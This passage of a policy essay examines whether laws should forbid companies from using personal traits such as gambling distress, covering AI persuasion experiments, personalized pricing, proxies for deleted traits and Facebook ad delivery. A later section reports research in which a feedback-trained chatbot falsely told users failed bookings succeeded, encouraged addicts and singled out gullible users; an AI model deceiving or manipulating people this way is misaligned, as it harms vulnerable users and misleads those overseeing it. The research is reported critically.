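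Secrecy seems less essential than the definition suggests. A gambler may know exactly why the bonus arrived and still be unable to ignore it. If secrecy were required, the site could escape the charge by explaining in the email how it chose the recipients.

### Privacy and solidarity

Nissenbaum argues in *Privacy in Context* (2010), one of the main philosophical accounts of privacy, that people share information under the norms of a particular setting, and that a company violates their privacy when it moves the information in a way those norms don't allow. A patient who tells a doctor about a miscarriage expects the doctor to tell a specialist but not an advertiser. Telling the advertiser would violate her privacy even if the advertiser only wanted to offer her a discount and she never responded.

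Solidarity is the reason behind the rules on genes and past cancer. In *The Struggle for the Soul of Health Insurance* (1993), the political scientist Deborah Stone contrasts it with actuarial fairness, under which each person pays for their own expected claims. A supporter of solidarity wants to forbid a trait because it predicts costs well, whether or not it is a secret or a weakness.

The table shows how far each reason counts against five uses of a trait.

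| Use of the trait | Unequal treatment | Manipulation | Privacy | Solidarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race, to set a loan's interest rate | Strongly | No | Weakly | Weakly |
| Past cancer, to set a life insurance premium | Possibly | No | Strongly | Strongly |
| Pregnancy inferred from purchases, to send coupons | Possibly | Possibly | Strongly | No |
| Gambling distress, to send bonuses | Possibly | Strongly | Possibly | No |
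| Not comparing prices, to raise a premium | No | Possibly | Possibly | No |

### A test for weakened judgment

Manipulation is the reason that best fits behavior-optimizing systems, but "exploiting weaknesses" is too vague to determine which traits to forbid. A more precise test could treat a trait as suspect when using it increases a person's response by weakening their judgment rather than by increasing the benefit they receive. Bar-Gill applies the same idea to prices, distinguishing between charging people more because they like a product and charging them more because of a bias.

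Suppose that a person buys when

v + m > p

where v is what the product is worth to them on careful reflection, m is how much they overestimate it in the moment, and p is the price. Ana values a 30-pound jacket at 35 pounds and makes no mistake, so she buys it and is 5 pounds better off. Ben would value it at 20 pounds on reflection but overestimates it by 15. He also buys it, and is 10 pounds worse off. A trait that makes people more like Ana is harmless under the test, and a trait that makes people more like Ben is suspect.

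The two sales look identical in the seller's records, just as a contented bettor and a desperate one look the same in the betting site's data. A regulator would therefore need some other sign of m, such as how often people with the trait return what they bought, complain, or ask the company to block them.

The betting site could also test a delay by letting a random half of its users claim a bonus at once and making the other half confirm the next day. Suppose that, with the delay, the bonus still raised spending by 2 pounds among the 900 ordinary users but by only 10 pounds, instead of 40, among the 100 in distress. Most of the bonus's effect on the distressed users would then have depended on reaching them at the right moment. The experiment wouldn't be conclusive, because some users would forget to confirm, and an addiction can outlast a day's wait.

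### How ten traits fare

**Childhood** is the clearest case. An American Psychological Association task force concluded in 2004 that children under about eight generally don't recognize that an advertisement is trying to persuade them. An advertiser who targets a six-year-old therefore profits from a gap in the child's judgment. The argument is weaker for a 16-year-old, who understands what advertising is for but may still be more impulsive than an adult.

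**Cognitive decline** weakens judgment by definition, but companies seldom have a diagnosis and are more likely to use age. In *The Age of Reason* (2009), Agarwal, Driscoll and colleagues found that middle-aged Americans borrowed on better terms than younger or older ones, and that financial mistakes were least common at around 53. These are averages, and many 80-year-olds make better decisions than many 30-year-olds, so a ban on using old age would cover plenty of people with sound judgment.

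**Addiction** is suspect when the product feeds it, but not when a pharmacy advertises nicotine patches to smokers, who respond because they have more to gain. Applying the test to a trait therefore requires knowing the product. Some economists would reject even the gambling case. Becker and Murphy's *A Theory of Rational Addiction* (1988) models addicts as people who foresee the consequences and choose accordingly, which would make m zero. That model doesn't easily explain why some gamblers ask betting companies to lock them out.

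**Debt** can raise both v and m. A borrower with expensive debts gains more than others from a cheaper loan, but may also be too worried to compare offers. The evidence that money worries impair judgment is mixed. In *Poverty Impedes Cognitive Function* (2013), Mani, Mullainathan and colleagues found that Indian sugarcane farmers did worse on reasoning tests before the harvest, when they were short of money, than after it. Carvalho, Meier and Wang (2016) found no such difference between low-income Americans tested before payday and those tested after it.

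Debt also exposes a gap in the test. Someone facing eviction may take a loan at a ruinous rate because every alternative is worse. Her judgment is sound and the loan benefits her, so it passes the test, even though the lender charges that rate only because she is desperate. Objecting to the rate requires a different basis, such as a rule against exploiting need.

**Grief** raises the real value of some things, such as a funeral or counseling. It may also make people worse at weighing costs. Lerner, Li and Weber found in *The Financial Costs of Sadness* (2013) that people made to feel sad gave up more future money to be paid immediately than people in a neutral state did. But sadness induced in a laboratory is very different from grief over a parent's death.

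**Mood** is similar but changes by the hour. A film service that suggests a comedy to someone who feels low may be giving them what they want, but a shop that times its offers for when they feel low may not be. **Personality** is also an unclear case. An advertisement that tells outgoing people a phone is good for parties might inform them of a benefit they care about, or it might only flatter them. Using impulsiveness is more suspect than using most other personality traits.

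A buyer may ignore a price increase because they are rich, because they love the product, or because they didn't notice it. Only the third reason involves weak judgment, but a pricing model that estimates price sensitivity as a single number doesn't distinguish among the three.

This test gives little basis for forbidding **race** or **sex**. There is no reason to think that either weakens judgment, and each can be relevant to a real benefit, as with cosmetics for darker skin. The case for forbidding them rests on unequal treatment.

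### Does knowing a trait make a message more persuasive?

Forbidding the use of personal data would do little to prevent manipulation if the data add nothing to a company's power over people. Since 2024, several research groups have tested whether they do, mostly by having a language model tailor a message to its reader and comparing it with an untailored one. The groups disagree about whether tailoring helps, but most of the gains they have found are small.

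In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) asked 120 people to choose between iPhone advertisements that GPT-3 had written for opposite personality types. Extraverted people preferred the version written for extraverts, with a standardized coefficient of 0.40 (0 means no relationship). Openness and conscientiousness also predicted preferences, but agreeableness did not. When they repeated the test with 471 people, the three effects shrank to between 0.16 and 0.29. Telling participants that an AI had tailored the advertisements to personality types made no significant difference, which is a reason not to rely on disclosure.

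In those two tests, participants compared one tailored advertisement with another, so the ratings can't show whether either would work better than a good general one. However, *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024) reported that political advertisements matched to personality were more effective than unmatched ones.

In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) compared tailored messages with a strong general message. GPT-4 wrote short political arguments, some tailored to as many as nine facts about the reader, such as age, gender and party. Tailored messages moved opinion by 4.83 percentage points and the best general message by 6.20, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Using more facts didn't reliably help, and no single fact worked better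 than the others. On sanctions against China, the tailored message was about 40% less persuasive than the general one. In their *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), they stressed that tailoring might still prove more persuasive with later models or other methods.

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate social and political questions online with either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and politics. GPT-4 with this data had 81% higher odds of moving people towards its side than a human opponent without it. The paper originally reported that GPT-4 also did significantly better with the data than without, which for a time seemed to be a reason to forbid using these traits.

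That last claim rested on a calculation error. According to the *Author Correction* (2026), GPT-4 with personal data had an estimated 49% advantage over GPT-4 without it, but the plausible range runs from slightly below zero to 128%. The experiment is therefore good evidence that GPT-4 with personal data can out-argue people, but it is inconclusive about how much the data contributed.

The largest study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), is much more precise. It used conversations between 76,977 British adults and 19 models on 707 political issues, and tested three ways of personalizing, including training a model to select replies suited to the participant's attitudes and background. Personalization increased persuasion by 0.43 percentage points on average, and no method added more than 1 point. Telling the model to use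 facts and evidence added 2.29 points compared with a basic instruction to be persuasive, about five times the average effect of personalization.

Other results are mixed. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. In a trial reported in *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026), parents read a letter about climate change from either their own future child or an unspecified future person. The personal version made no significant difference to their support for climate policies or willingness to donate.

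In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) gave people a 10-cent bonus and showed them appeals from six charities. In their first experiment, with 658 people, appeals tailored to the reader's age, gender, politics and religiosity raised no more than general ones. In the second, with 642 people, tailored appeals received 13.7% of the bonus and general ones 11.1%, a real gain but only about a quarter of a cent. Pooling earlier studies doesn't yet resolve the disagreement between these results, because only one of the 12 estimates in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025), which compared models with human persuaders, involved personalization.

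Age, party and religion are fairly stable, but data on a person's momentary state might work differently. In *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026), 24 people in virtual-reality headsets talked to a chatbot that argued against their opinions. In some conversations, the chatbot secretly received their heart rate and pupil size. Before they learned of the sensing, participants rated the chatbot 1.42 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale when it had the data. Across all conversations, including those after the researchers disclosed the sensing, participants' opinions moved towards the chatbot's position in 53% of conversations with the data and 26% without it.

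The effects are large, but the sample was very small. Only the chatbot with the data had instructions to infer the person's state and choose a suitable tone, so the instructions may account for part of the difference. The result justifies further study of bodily data but doesn't prove that they give a chatbot unusual power.

Most of these experiments involved a single sitting. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) followed 992 people who discussed relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days. How close people felt to the chatbot, and how competent and useful they found it, depended more on repeated use than on whether it knew anything about them. Personalization did affect how they sought advice and shared information. If it leads people to disclose more, a system could learn more of their traits without asking directly.

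This doesn't settle the betting site's case, because the site doesn't tailor its offer. It sends every recipient the same 5-pound bonus and uses personal data only to decide who receives it. In the political experiments, researchers assigned people to messages at random and measured whether better wording changed more minds. They didn't test how much a company gains by finding the few people who respond strongly to an ordinary offer, or recruit people because they were addicted, in debt or bereaved. The small effects of tailoring are a good reason to doubt that knowing someone's age or party gives a chatbot great power over their opinions, but they are weak evidence about what a list of problem gamblers is worth to a bookmaker.

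### Who gains from personalized prices?

Some economists object that forbidding traits can hurt the people it is supposed to help. A seller that charges everyone the same price may set it too high for poorer buyers, whereas a seller that can recognize them may charge them less.

The best-known evidence comes from ZipRecruiter, an American recruitment site that charges employers a monthly fee. In *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare*, Dubé and Misra (2022) randomly varied the fee quoted to new customers and used the results to estimate what each type of employer would pay. The most profitable single price was 327 dollars. Under personalized prices, 63% of customers would pay less than that, and the company's expected profit would be 19% higher. The customers who gained tended to be smaller employers.

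But total consumer surplus (what buyers would be willing to pay, minus what they do pay) would fall by 25%, because the remaining customers would lose more in total than the majority would gain. With prices capped at 499 dollars, it would fall by only 2%. Whether personalized pricing would be good for customers overall therefore depends partly on how much extra weight one gives to those who gain least from a single price.

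The 63% also depends on the price used for comparison. ZipRecruiter was charging everyone 99 dollars before the research began, and nobody in the follow-up experiment received a personalized price below that. Customers gained only relative to a higher price that the company could have charged but hadn't.

Dubé and Misra also simulated the effect of a law barring the company from using some of its data. None of the 62 combinations they tried left customers as a whole better off than the best single price. Barring some data, such as the employer's state, helped customers, but barring other data hurt them. When the company could use only information about the benefits an employer offered its staff, average consumer surplus was almost a dollar lower than when it could also use the type of company and the number of jobs advertised. This can happen when a company with coarser data groups small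 employers with larger ones and charges them all more.

*Personalized Pricing Is Good, Actually* (2026), from the technology trade association CCIA, cites this study to argue that personalized pricing mostly means discounts for price-sensitive shoppers, who often have lower incomes. The paper mentions that over 60% of buyers would pay less than the best single price, but omits that total consumer surplus fell. The study is also weak evidence about low-income households, since the buyers were businesses and the model left out competing sellers.

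CCIA was replying to Gavin Sicard and Hal Singer, who argue in The Sling that even a discount may leave shoppers no better off. Someone willing to pay $2.65 for eggs gains nothing from a personal price of $2.65, even if the normal price is $3. CCIA answers that shops can only guess what people would pay, and must leave a margin because customers who are charged too much will go elsewhere. That is a good reply for eggs, which shoppers buy weekly and can easily find at another store, but a weaker one for products that people rarely compare, or for customers whom the seller has chosen because they never shop around.

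### Should the law restrict data or practices?

The Centre for Information Policy Leadership, the think tank that warned of more invasive profiling, would rather regulate conduct by defining specific unfair practices, such as manipulative interfaces, coercive requests for consent, and personalization that deceives people or intentionally bypasses what they want. It doubts that there is much evidence of harm behind the demand for new categories. The European Commission reported that 37% of consumers had the impression that a company knew their vulnerabilities and used them commercially, but the Centre emphasizes that this was only an impression.

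Regulating conduct has the advantage of leaving a company free to use the same data to help someone. It works well for practices that harm anyone who encounters them, such as a cancel button that doesn't work, but less well when the harm comes from how people are selected. Few lists of unfair practices would include sending a customer a £5 bonus. If a gambling site sends that bonus to 100 people because they can't stop gambling, it is objectionable only because of how the site chose them. The word "intentionally" is also a problem, because an optimizer can find those 100 people without anyone intending it to.

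Consumer and digital-rights groups want to restrict personalization as a whole rather than particular traits. BEUC recommends that apps and websites personalize content only when the user asks for it, that sellers use tracking and profiling only to reduce prices, and that the EU consider banning advertising based on tracking or profiling. If personalization is off by default, nobody has to decide in advance whether to forbid the use of grief or impulsiveness. Domínguez de Olazábal objects that an off switch leaves people to protect themselves, and compares it to cookie banners, which companies made so hard to get through that people blamed the privacy rules for the annoyance.

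If personalization stayed off until users turned it on, people who never look at their settings would lose some useful services, such as the kind of targeted reminder that helped New York students claim financial aid. The rule might also protect the people most at risk less than its supporters hope, because the betting site could offer a bonus for turning personalization on, and its users in distress would probably be among the first to accept.

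## Does a system relearn a trait that was deleted?

The simplest way to obey a ban on a trait is to delete it from the data the model uses. The betting site would remove the column that shows which users are in gambling distress, retrain its software and keep sending bonuses. How much this protects the 100 gamblers depends on what the site's other data reveal about them. Research on advertising and chatbots suggests that such data can reveal enough for the software to treat people much as it did before.

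### Averaging over a guess

Let s stand for the forbidden trait, x for everything else the system holds about a person, and Y for the response it predicts. A well-trained model that has x but not s will predict

E[Y | x] = Σₛ E[Y | x, s] × P(s | x)

The sum runs over the possible values of s, which for the betting site are "in distress" and "not in distress". P(s | x) is the probability that someone with features x has that value of the trait. The prediction is therefore a weighted average of the predictions the model would make if it were given s, and the weights are the best guess about s that can be made from x.

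In *Discrimination-Free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes*, Zhang, Liu and Shi (2026) use this formula for an insurer that leaves gender or race out of its model, and call the resulting premium the "unawareness price". The formula follows from the law of total expectation, a basic rule of probability, so it holds even if no part of the software estimates the trait. For example, an engineer might find no distress score in the betting site's code, yet the site's predictions would still equal this average.

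A deleted trait keeps influencing decisions only when it affects the response and the remaining data reveal it. If people with and without the trait respond alike once x is known, the predictions inside the sum are equal and the weights don't matter. If x carries no information about the trait, the weights are the same for everyone, so the model can't treat anyone differently because of it.

### The betting site without its distress field

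Suppose that 60% of the 100 users in distress deposit money after 2 a.m., compared with 4% of the 900 other users. There are then 96 night-time depositors, and 60 of them are in distress, a chance of 0.625. Among the remaining 904 users, 40 are in distress, a chance of about 0.044.

The averaging formula applies to uplift as well. The bonus raises spending by 40 pounds for a user in distress and by 2 pounds for anyone else, so the expected uplift is

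deposits after 2 a.m.: 0.625 × £40 + 0.375 × £2 = £25.75

does not: 0.044 × £40 + 0.956 × £2 ≈ £3.68

The bonus costs 5 pounds, so the optimizer sends it only to the night-time depositors. It still reaches 60 of the 100 users in distress and 36 of the other 900, so a user in distress is 15 times as likely to get it as a user who isn't.

The software can act on a small chance that someone is in distress. If p is that chance, the expected uplift is 2 + 38p pounds, which exceeds 5 pounds whenever p is above about 8%. A person reading the same file would say that a user with an 8% chance of distress is almost certainly fine.

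Most sites would also have more than one clue. Suppose that this site records who deposits again within ten minutes of a loss, and that half of the users in distress and 5% of the others do so, regardless of when they play. The table shows who gets the bonus under different rules about the data.

| Data the model may use | Users in distress who get the bonus | Other users who get it | Gain to the site |
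|---|---|---|---|
| Distress itself | 100 | 0 | £3,500 |
| Hour of deposit | 60 | 36 | £1,992 |
| Hour of deposit and repeat deposits | 80 | 79 | £2,563 |
| Repeat deposits only | 50 | 45 | £1,615 |
| Nothing about the user | 100 | 900 | £800 |

With both clues, the site reaches 80 of the 100 and keeps almost three-quarters of its original gain. If a regulator banned the first clue, the hour of deposit, the site would still reach 50 through the second.

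In the last row, the site has no data about its users and sends everyone the bonus, because the average uplift of 5.80 pounds is above the cost. All 100 gamblers then get it, more than when the site could see the hour of deposit. As with gender in the lending study described earlier, hiding information doesn't always help the group that a ban is meant to protect. At a cost of 6 pounds, the same site would send no bonuses.

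These figures hold only if the model has learned the true averages, which takes a lot of data. Suppose users' spending varies with a standard deviation of 100 pounds, and the site tests the bonus on half of its 96 night-time depositors. Its estimate of their uplift would have a standard error of about 20 pounds, so the site could barely distinguish an uplift of 25.75 pounds from zero. With a million users and the same proportions, the standard error would be about 65 pence. Deleting a trait is therefore least effective at the largest companies, because they have the most users to experiment on.

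### Why training favors substitutes

Prince and Schwarcz (2020) argue in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data* that software will almost inevitably use proxies when the law forbids a trait that is "directly predictive". They call a trait directly predictive when it contains information about the outcome that no permitted data capture more directly.

Their argument starts with how machine learning selects variables. A traditional statistician chooses variables based on an idea about what causes the outcome, whereas machine learning searches the data for any correlation that improves the prediction. When a useful trait is missing, every feature that correlates with it becomes more useful, so training gives them more weight. If the company then removes the obvious substitutes, such as ZIP codes, training shifts the weight to less obvious ones, and this can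 happen without anyone intending or noticing it.

Not every unequal result involves a proxy in this sense. Prince and Schwarcz imagine a life insurer whose model charges more to members of a Facebook group. The group campaigns for African Americans to have better access to tests for BRCA gene variants, which greatly raise the risk of some cancers. Members are more likely to have relatives with these cancers. If the insurer added applicants' genetic risk to its model, membership would probably stop predicting claims, so membership is a proxy for genetic risk. The higher price may also fall mainly on African Americans. But adding race to the model would probably leave membership just as predictive, so membership isn't a proxy for race.

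The same test applies to the betting site. The hour of deposit adds nothing to the prediction once the model has the distress field, so the hour was useful only as a sign of distress. A site that has deleted its distress records can't run this test, and neither can the insurers that stopped collecting gender.

More data can also make a proxy unnecessary. Prince and Schwarcz expect less proxy use when a trait predicts the outcome only because it stands in for something the company could measure, such as whether a job applicant finished college. Advocate General Kokott made a similar argument about sex in insurance. But gambling distress directly causes the extra spending, so better data about users would mostly help the site find the distress.

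A company can't recover a deleted trait if its permitted data contain no trace of it, so it is too strong to say that systems in general relearn deleted traits "almost inevitably". *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) measures how strong the trace is by training a second model to predict the protected trait from all the remaining features. The score is how often that model ranks a random person with the trait above a random person without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect recovery scores 1. The hour of deposit alone would score 0.78 for gambling distress. A high score means that a model could recover the trait, but whether doing so improves its predictions depends on the outcome it predicts.

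### Facebook's audiences without the protected fields

The closest real-world test of deletion comes from Facebook, whose Lookalike Audiences tool took an advertiser's list of people, such as past customers, and found other users who resembled them. In March 2019, Facebook settled a lawsuit over housing discrimination by agreeing to provide a modified tool for housing, credit and job advertisements. The new version ignored users' age, gender, relationship status, religious views, political views, school, ZIP code and "interested in" profile field.

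Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"*, gave both versions the same lists and compared the results. They took the lists from public voter records in New York and North Carolina, which listed each person's gender and age and, in North Carolina, race and party. To measure gender and age, they ran the same advertisement to both audiences and used Facebook's delivery reports. Facebook doesn't report race or party, so for those they estimated what share of a much larger voter list each audience contained.

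| People on the advertiser's list | What the researchers measured | Original tool | Tool without the protected fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | Women among those who saw the ad | 96.1% | 91.2% |
| Men | Men among those who saw the ad | Over 99% | Over 95% |
| Black voters | Share of Black / white voters included | 61.0% / 16.0% | 62.3% / 12.3% |
| White voters | Share of Black / white voters included | 16.9% / 42.0% | 10.4% / 35.8% |
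| Democrats | Share of Democrats / Republicans included | 51.6% / 31.8% | 42.2% / 25.8% |
| Republicans | Share of Democrats / Republicans included | 28.1% / 50.0% | 25.0% / 47.0% |

Even after Facebook removed gender and seven other fields, a list of women produced an audience that was 91% women. The audiences matched the lists almost as well on age. Both tools produced audiences with an average age of about 22 from a list of people aged 18 to 24, and between 57 and 63 from a list of people over 65.

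The results for race and party are less certain, because most people in the audiences weren't on the researchers' voter lists. Sapiezynski and colleagues call them suggestive. But when they repeated the race test with 20 separate lists of Black voters and 20 of white voters, the skew persisted each time, though it was slightly weaker in the modified tool.

The researchers also tested the tool for finding people similar to an employer's current staff. They used Facebook's own employees, whom they reached by generating millions of possible company email addresses. The advertisement went to an audience that was 88% men, compared with 54% for an audience built from random phone numbers. An employer who chose the modified tool to avoid discriminating could still have got this result.

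Sapiezynski and colleagues didn't accuse Facebook of building the tool incorrectly or breaking the settlement. The tool matched people by their online behavior, and men and women behave differently enough online for that to separate them. A betting site that uploaded a list of the customers who responded most to bonuses might likewise get an audience with many people in distress, though neither company had recorded distress. (Meta, Facebook's owner, later dropped the modified tool under a settlement with the US government, which the section on enforcement covers.)

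### Who sees a neutral advertisement?

In *Discrimination through optimization* (2019), Ali, Korolova and colleagues studied the next stage, in which Facebook's software decides who in the audience sees each advertisement. They spent more than $8,500 on hundreds of advertisements for the study.

Researchers ran different Facebook advertisements targeted at the same audience, at the same time and with the same budget, so that each faced the same competition from other advertisers. They never asked Facebook to favor a gender or race. Facebook showed a bodybuilding advertisement to an audience that was over 75% men on average, and a cosmetics advertisement to one that was over 90% women.

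Those two examples might just reflect people's interests, but job advertisements showed the same pattern. In the most extreme cases, the audience was 90% men and 72% white for lumber job advertisements, 85% women for supermarket cashier advertisements, and 75% Black for taxi company advertisements. The audience was over 72% Black for some housing advertisements and about 51% Black for others.

Users' reactions could have caused this if men clicked on the lumber advertisements and the software then showed them to more men. To check, Ali and colleagues made pictures meant to appeal to men or women about 98% transparent, so that people saw only a white square. Across all US users, the audience was still roughly 60% men for the invisible "male" pictures and about 45% men for the "female" ones. Nobody could have reacted to pictures they couldn't see, so Facebook's software must have classified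 the images automatically and predicted who would want them.

The share of men also changed when the researchers varied only the budget, falling from over 55% with very low budgets to under 45% with high ones. This is probably because other advertisers bid more for women, so low-budget campaigns lose those auctions. A campaign can therefore miss a group even if the software makes no prediction about how its members will respond.

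These experiments are strong evidence that neutral instructions from an advertiser don't produce neutral delivery. They are weaker evidence about whether a system relearns a deleted trait, because the researchers couldn't see which data Facebook's delivery software used, and it may have used gender directly.

### Clicks on scam advertisements

Meta reportedly shows more scam advertisements to people who click on them, which raises a different problem. The internal documents that Horwitz and Tham described for Reuters come from Meta's finance, lobbying, engineering and safety divisions and date from 2021 to 2025, according to the Gulf Times version of the story. TheWrap's *Meta Rakes in Over $16 Billion on Fraudulent Ads* reports that, according to one of these documents from December 2024, Meta's platforms carried an average of 15 billion "higher-risk" scam advertisements a day.

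A click on a scam is good evidence that a person can be fooled, though no legislator would put it on a list of traits. Meta wouldn't need a field for gullibility, old age or debt to find such people, so deleting those fields might change very little. The betting site could infer something about a hidden condition from the hour of deposit, whereas a click on a scam is itself an example of the weakness the scammer wants to exploit.

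The evidence is limited because the published accounts don't include how many more scams a person sees after clicking on one. In December 2026, the European Commission reached a preliminary finding that Meta had done too little about scams on Facebook and Instagram. *EU Says Meta Failed to Curb Scam Ads on Facebook and Instagram* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the Commission called for better checks on advertisers and easier ways to report scams. These steps could reduce the number of scams, but they wouldn't stop the software from showing the remaining ones to the people most likely to click.

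### What language models can infer from text

A betting site can at least find and delete the data column that records users' distress, but a chatbot company stores conversations, where a trait can be spread across hundreds of ordinary remarks. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who complains online about waiting for a "hook turn" on the way to work. GPT-4 inferred that the writer lived in Melbourne, where drivers make this unusual turn.

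Staab and colleagues had nine models guess eight traits, including age, sex, income, relationship status and place of birth, from 520 real Reddit profiles containing 5,814 comments. GPT-4's first guess was correct 85.5% of the time, and its first three guesses included the right answer 95.2% of the time. It was most accurate on sex (97.8%) and least accurate on income (62.5%). The researchers estimated that the models cost about a hundredth as much as human investigators and took far less time.

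A commercial tool then removed the places, ages, organizations, dates and similar details it detected in the comments. GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from about 86% to 55%. Slang and local habits still revealed where many writers lived. The tool helped most when people had stated a fact outright and least when the clues were subtle.

A chatbot can also steer a conversation to collect more clues. In 224 simulated conversations, GPT-4 chatted pleasantly while secretly trying to learn the user's home, age and sex. The users, also played by GPT-4, had instructions not to reveal these facts, but the chatbot got them right 59% of the time.

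The 85.5% figure probably overstates how well GPT-4 would do on people in general. The researchers chose forums where users tend to reveal personal details, and they counted an answer as correct if it matched their own reading of the profile, since they couldn't ask the writers. But GPT-4 is now an old model, and accuracy in the same test rose with capability, from 51% for the smallest version of Meta's Llama 2 to 66% for the largest.

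*Private Attribute Inference from Images with Vision-Language Models* (Tömekçe, Vero and colleagues, 2024) found that models could also infer personal traits from ordinary online photographs, with up to 77.6% accuracy. *Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) tested models on conversations containing stereotypical cues about the user. The models inferred the user's demographic group from these cues, and for some groups they continued to do so after the user had stated a different identity. *Profiling for Pennies* (2026) examines the privacy risks of AI agents, which can read the information they are given about a person and also search for more.

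Staab and colleagues didn't test whether models could infer weaknesses like gambling distress or gullibility, and they asked the models directly for guesses. A commercial chatbot might not be told to guess, and whether it would use a user's weakness anyway depends on what its training rewards.

### A chatbot that singled out gullible users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, by Williams, Carroll and colleagues, tested what happens when a chatbot is rewarded for user approval. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. They trained the model to produce more replies like the first group and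 fewer like the second, then repeated the process with new conversations.

At first, every simulated user could be won over by bad replies, and within a few rounds the chatbot learned to give them. When it acted as a booking assistant and its booking tool kept failing, it told users that their bookings had succeeded. In therapy-like conversations about problems such as gambling, drinking and theft, it encouraged users to give in to temptation. When a pharmacist with a lottery addiction considered selling medicine from her workplace to buy more tickets, the chatbot praised the plan and called it a kind of loan.

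The researchers then made most of the therapy users prefer good advice. The chatbot could read a short profile of each user. The profiles of the vulnerable users implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and the other profiles implied that the users made their own decisions. This is the setup described earlier, in which the chatbot learned to target a vulnerable 2% of users.

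These profiles gave the chatbot something very close to a forbidden input. In a follow-up, the researchers took away the description of the user as gullible and tried four alternatives:

- With no profile but a fairly revealing first message, the chatbot learned the harmful behavior faster than before.
- With no profile and a first message that revealed little, it struggled to tell the users apart after one message but had no trouble after two exchanges.
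- When both kinds of user started with identical information, it had to rely on how the conversation developed. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of those with others.
- When the only difference in the profiles was a favorite color, red for vulnerable users and blue for the rest, it learned to use the color, again faster than it had learned from the original profiles.

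Deleting the label therefore didn't protect the vulnerable users, and in two of the tests the harmful behavior appeared sooner. Williams and colleagues suggest that the word "gullible" may have made the safety-trained model more careful. If so, a ban on recording vulnerability could remove a cue that a chatbot might use to protect people. The 20% figure has a parallel in the betting example, where 36 users who weren't in distress got the bonus because they resembled users who were.

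In the follow-up, however, half of the users were vulnerable. The experiment therefore shows that the model could find vulnerable users when they were labeled and made up 2% of users, and when they were unlabeled and made up 50%. It doesn't show whether the model could find them when they were unlabeled and made up only 2%.

Ordinary safeguards did poorly. On standard tests for flattery and toxic language, the chatbot trained with 2% vulnerable users scored about the same as the original model. Adding conventional safety examples had little effect on its harmful behavior, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations before training worked somewhat better, but the booking assistant then learned to talk users out of booking instead of lying to them. When the researchers let the chatbot write out its reasoning, it almost always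 justified its harmful replies as good for the user. The next section covers methods designed to stop a model from using a trait.

The experiment's main weakness is that the researchers designed the users. They made some users reward harmful replies and supplied clues that distinguished them from the rest. Real people rate few of their conversations, and a vulnerable person might give a thumbs-down for many reasons. The researchers also had trouble training on conversations of up to ten exchanges, so the experiment doesn't show what a chatbot might learn about someone over months.

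Some evidence suggests that the basic problem extends beyond one small model and beyond simulated people. Williams and colleagues found similar harmful behavior in Google's Gemma 2 models, including one more than three times as large as their original model. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues found that training on human approval made models better at convincing real people that wrong answers were right.

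In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT flatter users and encourage impulsive actions. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company partly blamed a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It described a change in the chatbot's general behavior and didn't report whether ChatGPT had flattered some kinds of user more than others.

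## Can a model be built that does not use the trait?

After the betting site deletes its distress column, its model still reaches 60 of the 100 gamblers in distress by using the hour when they deposit money. Stronger methods change how a model learns or how it turns predictions into actions. Each method enforces a different definition of "not using" a trait, so a company or regulator has to choose a definition before choosing a method.

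### Definitions based on inputs and outcomes

As before, s is the forbidden trait and x is everything else the system holds about a person. Let a be the action the system picks. The weakest definition is omission, under which the action depends only on x:

a = f(x)

Omission permits every proxy in x. Its advantage is that a company needs no data about the trait to comply.

Independence is much stricter. People with and without the trait must get each action at the same rate:

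P(a | s) = P(a)

The company may use any data if the resulting rates are equal, but it has to know s for at least a sample of people to compare the rates.

Requiring prices to be statistically independent of the protected trait can rule out harmless factors. Lindholm and colleagues imagine two insurers whose customers' expected claims depend on one permitted factor and not at all on the trait. The factor has a correlation of 0.1 with the trait at the first insurer and none at the second. Under independence, only the second insurer may price on this factor, although the same customer would be expected to cost either insurer the same. The first insurer's price also fails two other common tests. Under equalized odds, people with the same actual claims must face the same range of prices whether or not they have the trait. Under predictive parity, people who pay the same price must have the same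 range of claims whether or not they have the trait.

A compromise is to allow differences that legitimate factors explain. If l stands for those factors, the condition is

P(a | s, l) = P(a | l)

For example, a lender could approve men and women at different rates overall, as long as the rates match among applicants with the same income and debts. Boonen and colleagues point out that this condition becomes demographic parity if no factor is legitimate, and amounts to omitting the trait if every factor in x is legitimate. The effect of the condition therefore depends largely on who decides which factors are legitimate. If the hour of deposit counted as legitimate, the betting site's night-time bonuses would meet the condition.

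Under a causal definition, the action must stay the same if a person's trait had been different, along with everything the trait causes:

a(if s were 1) = a(if s were 0), for the same person

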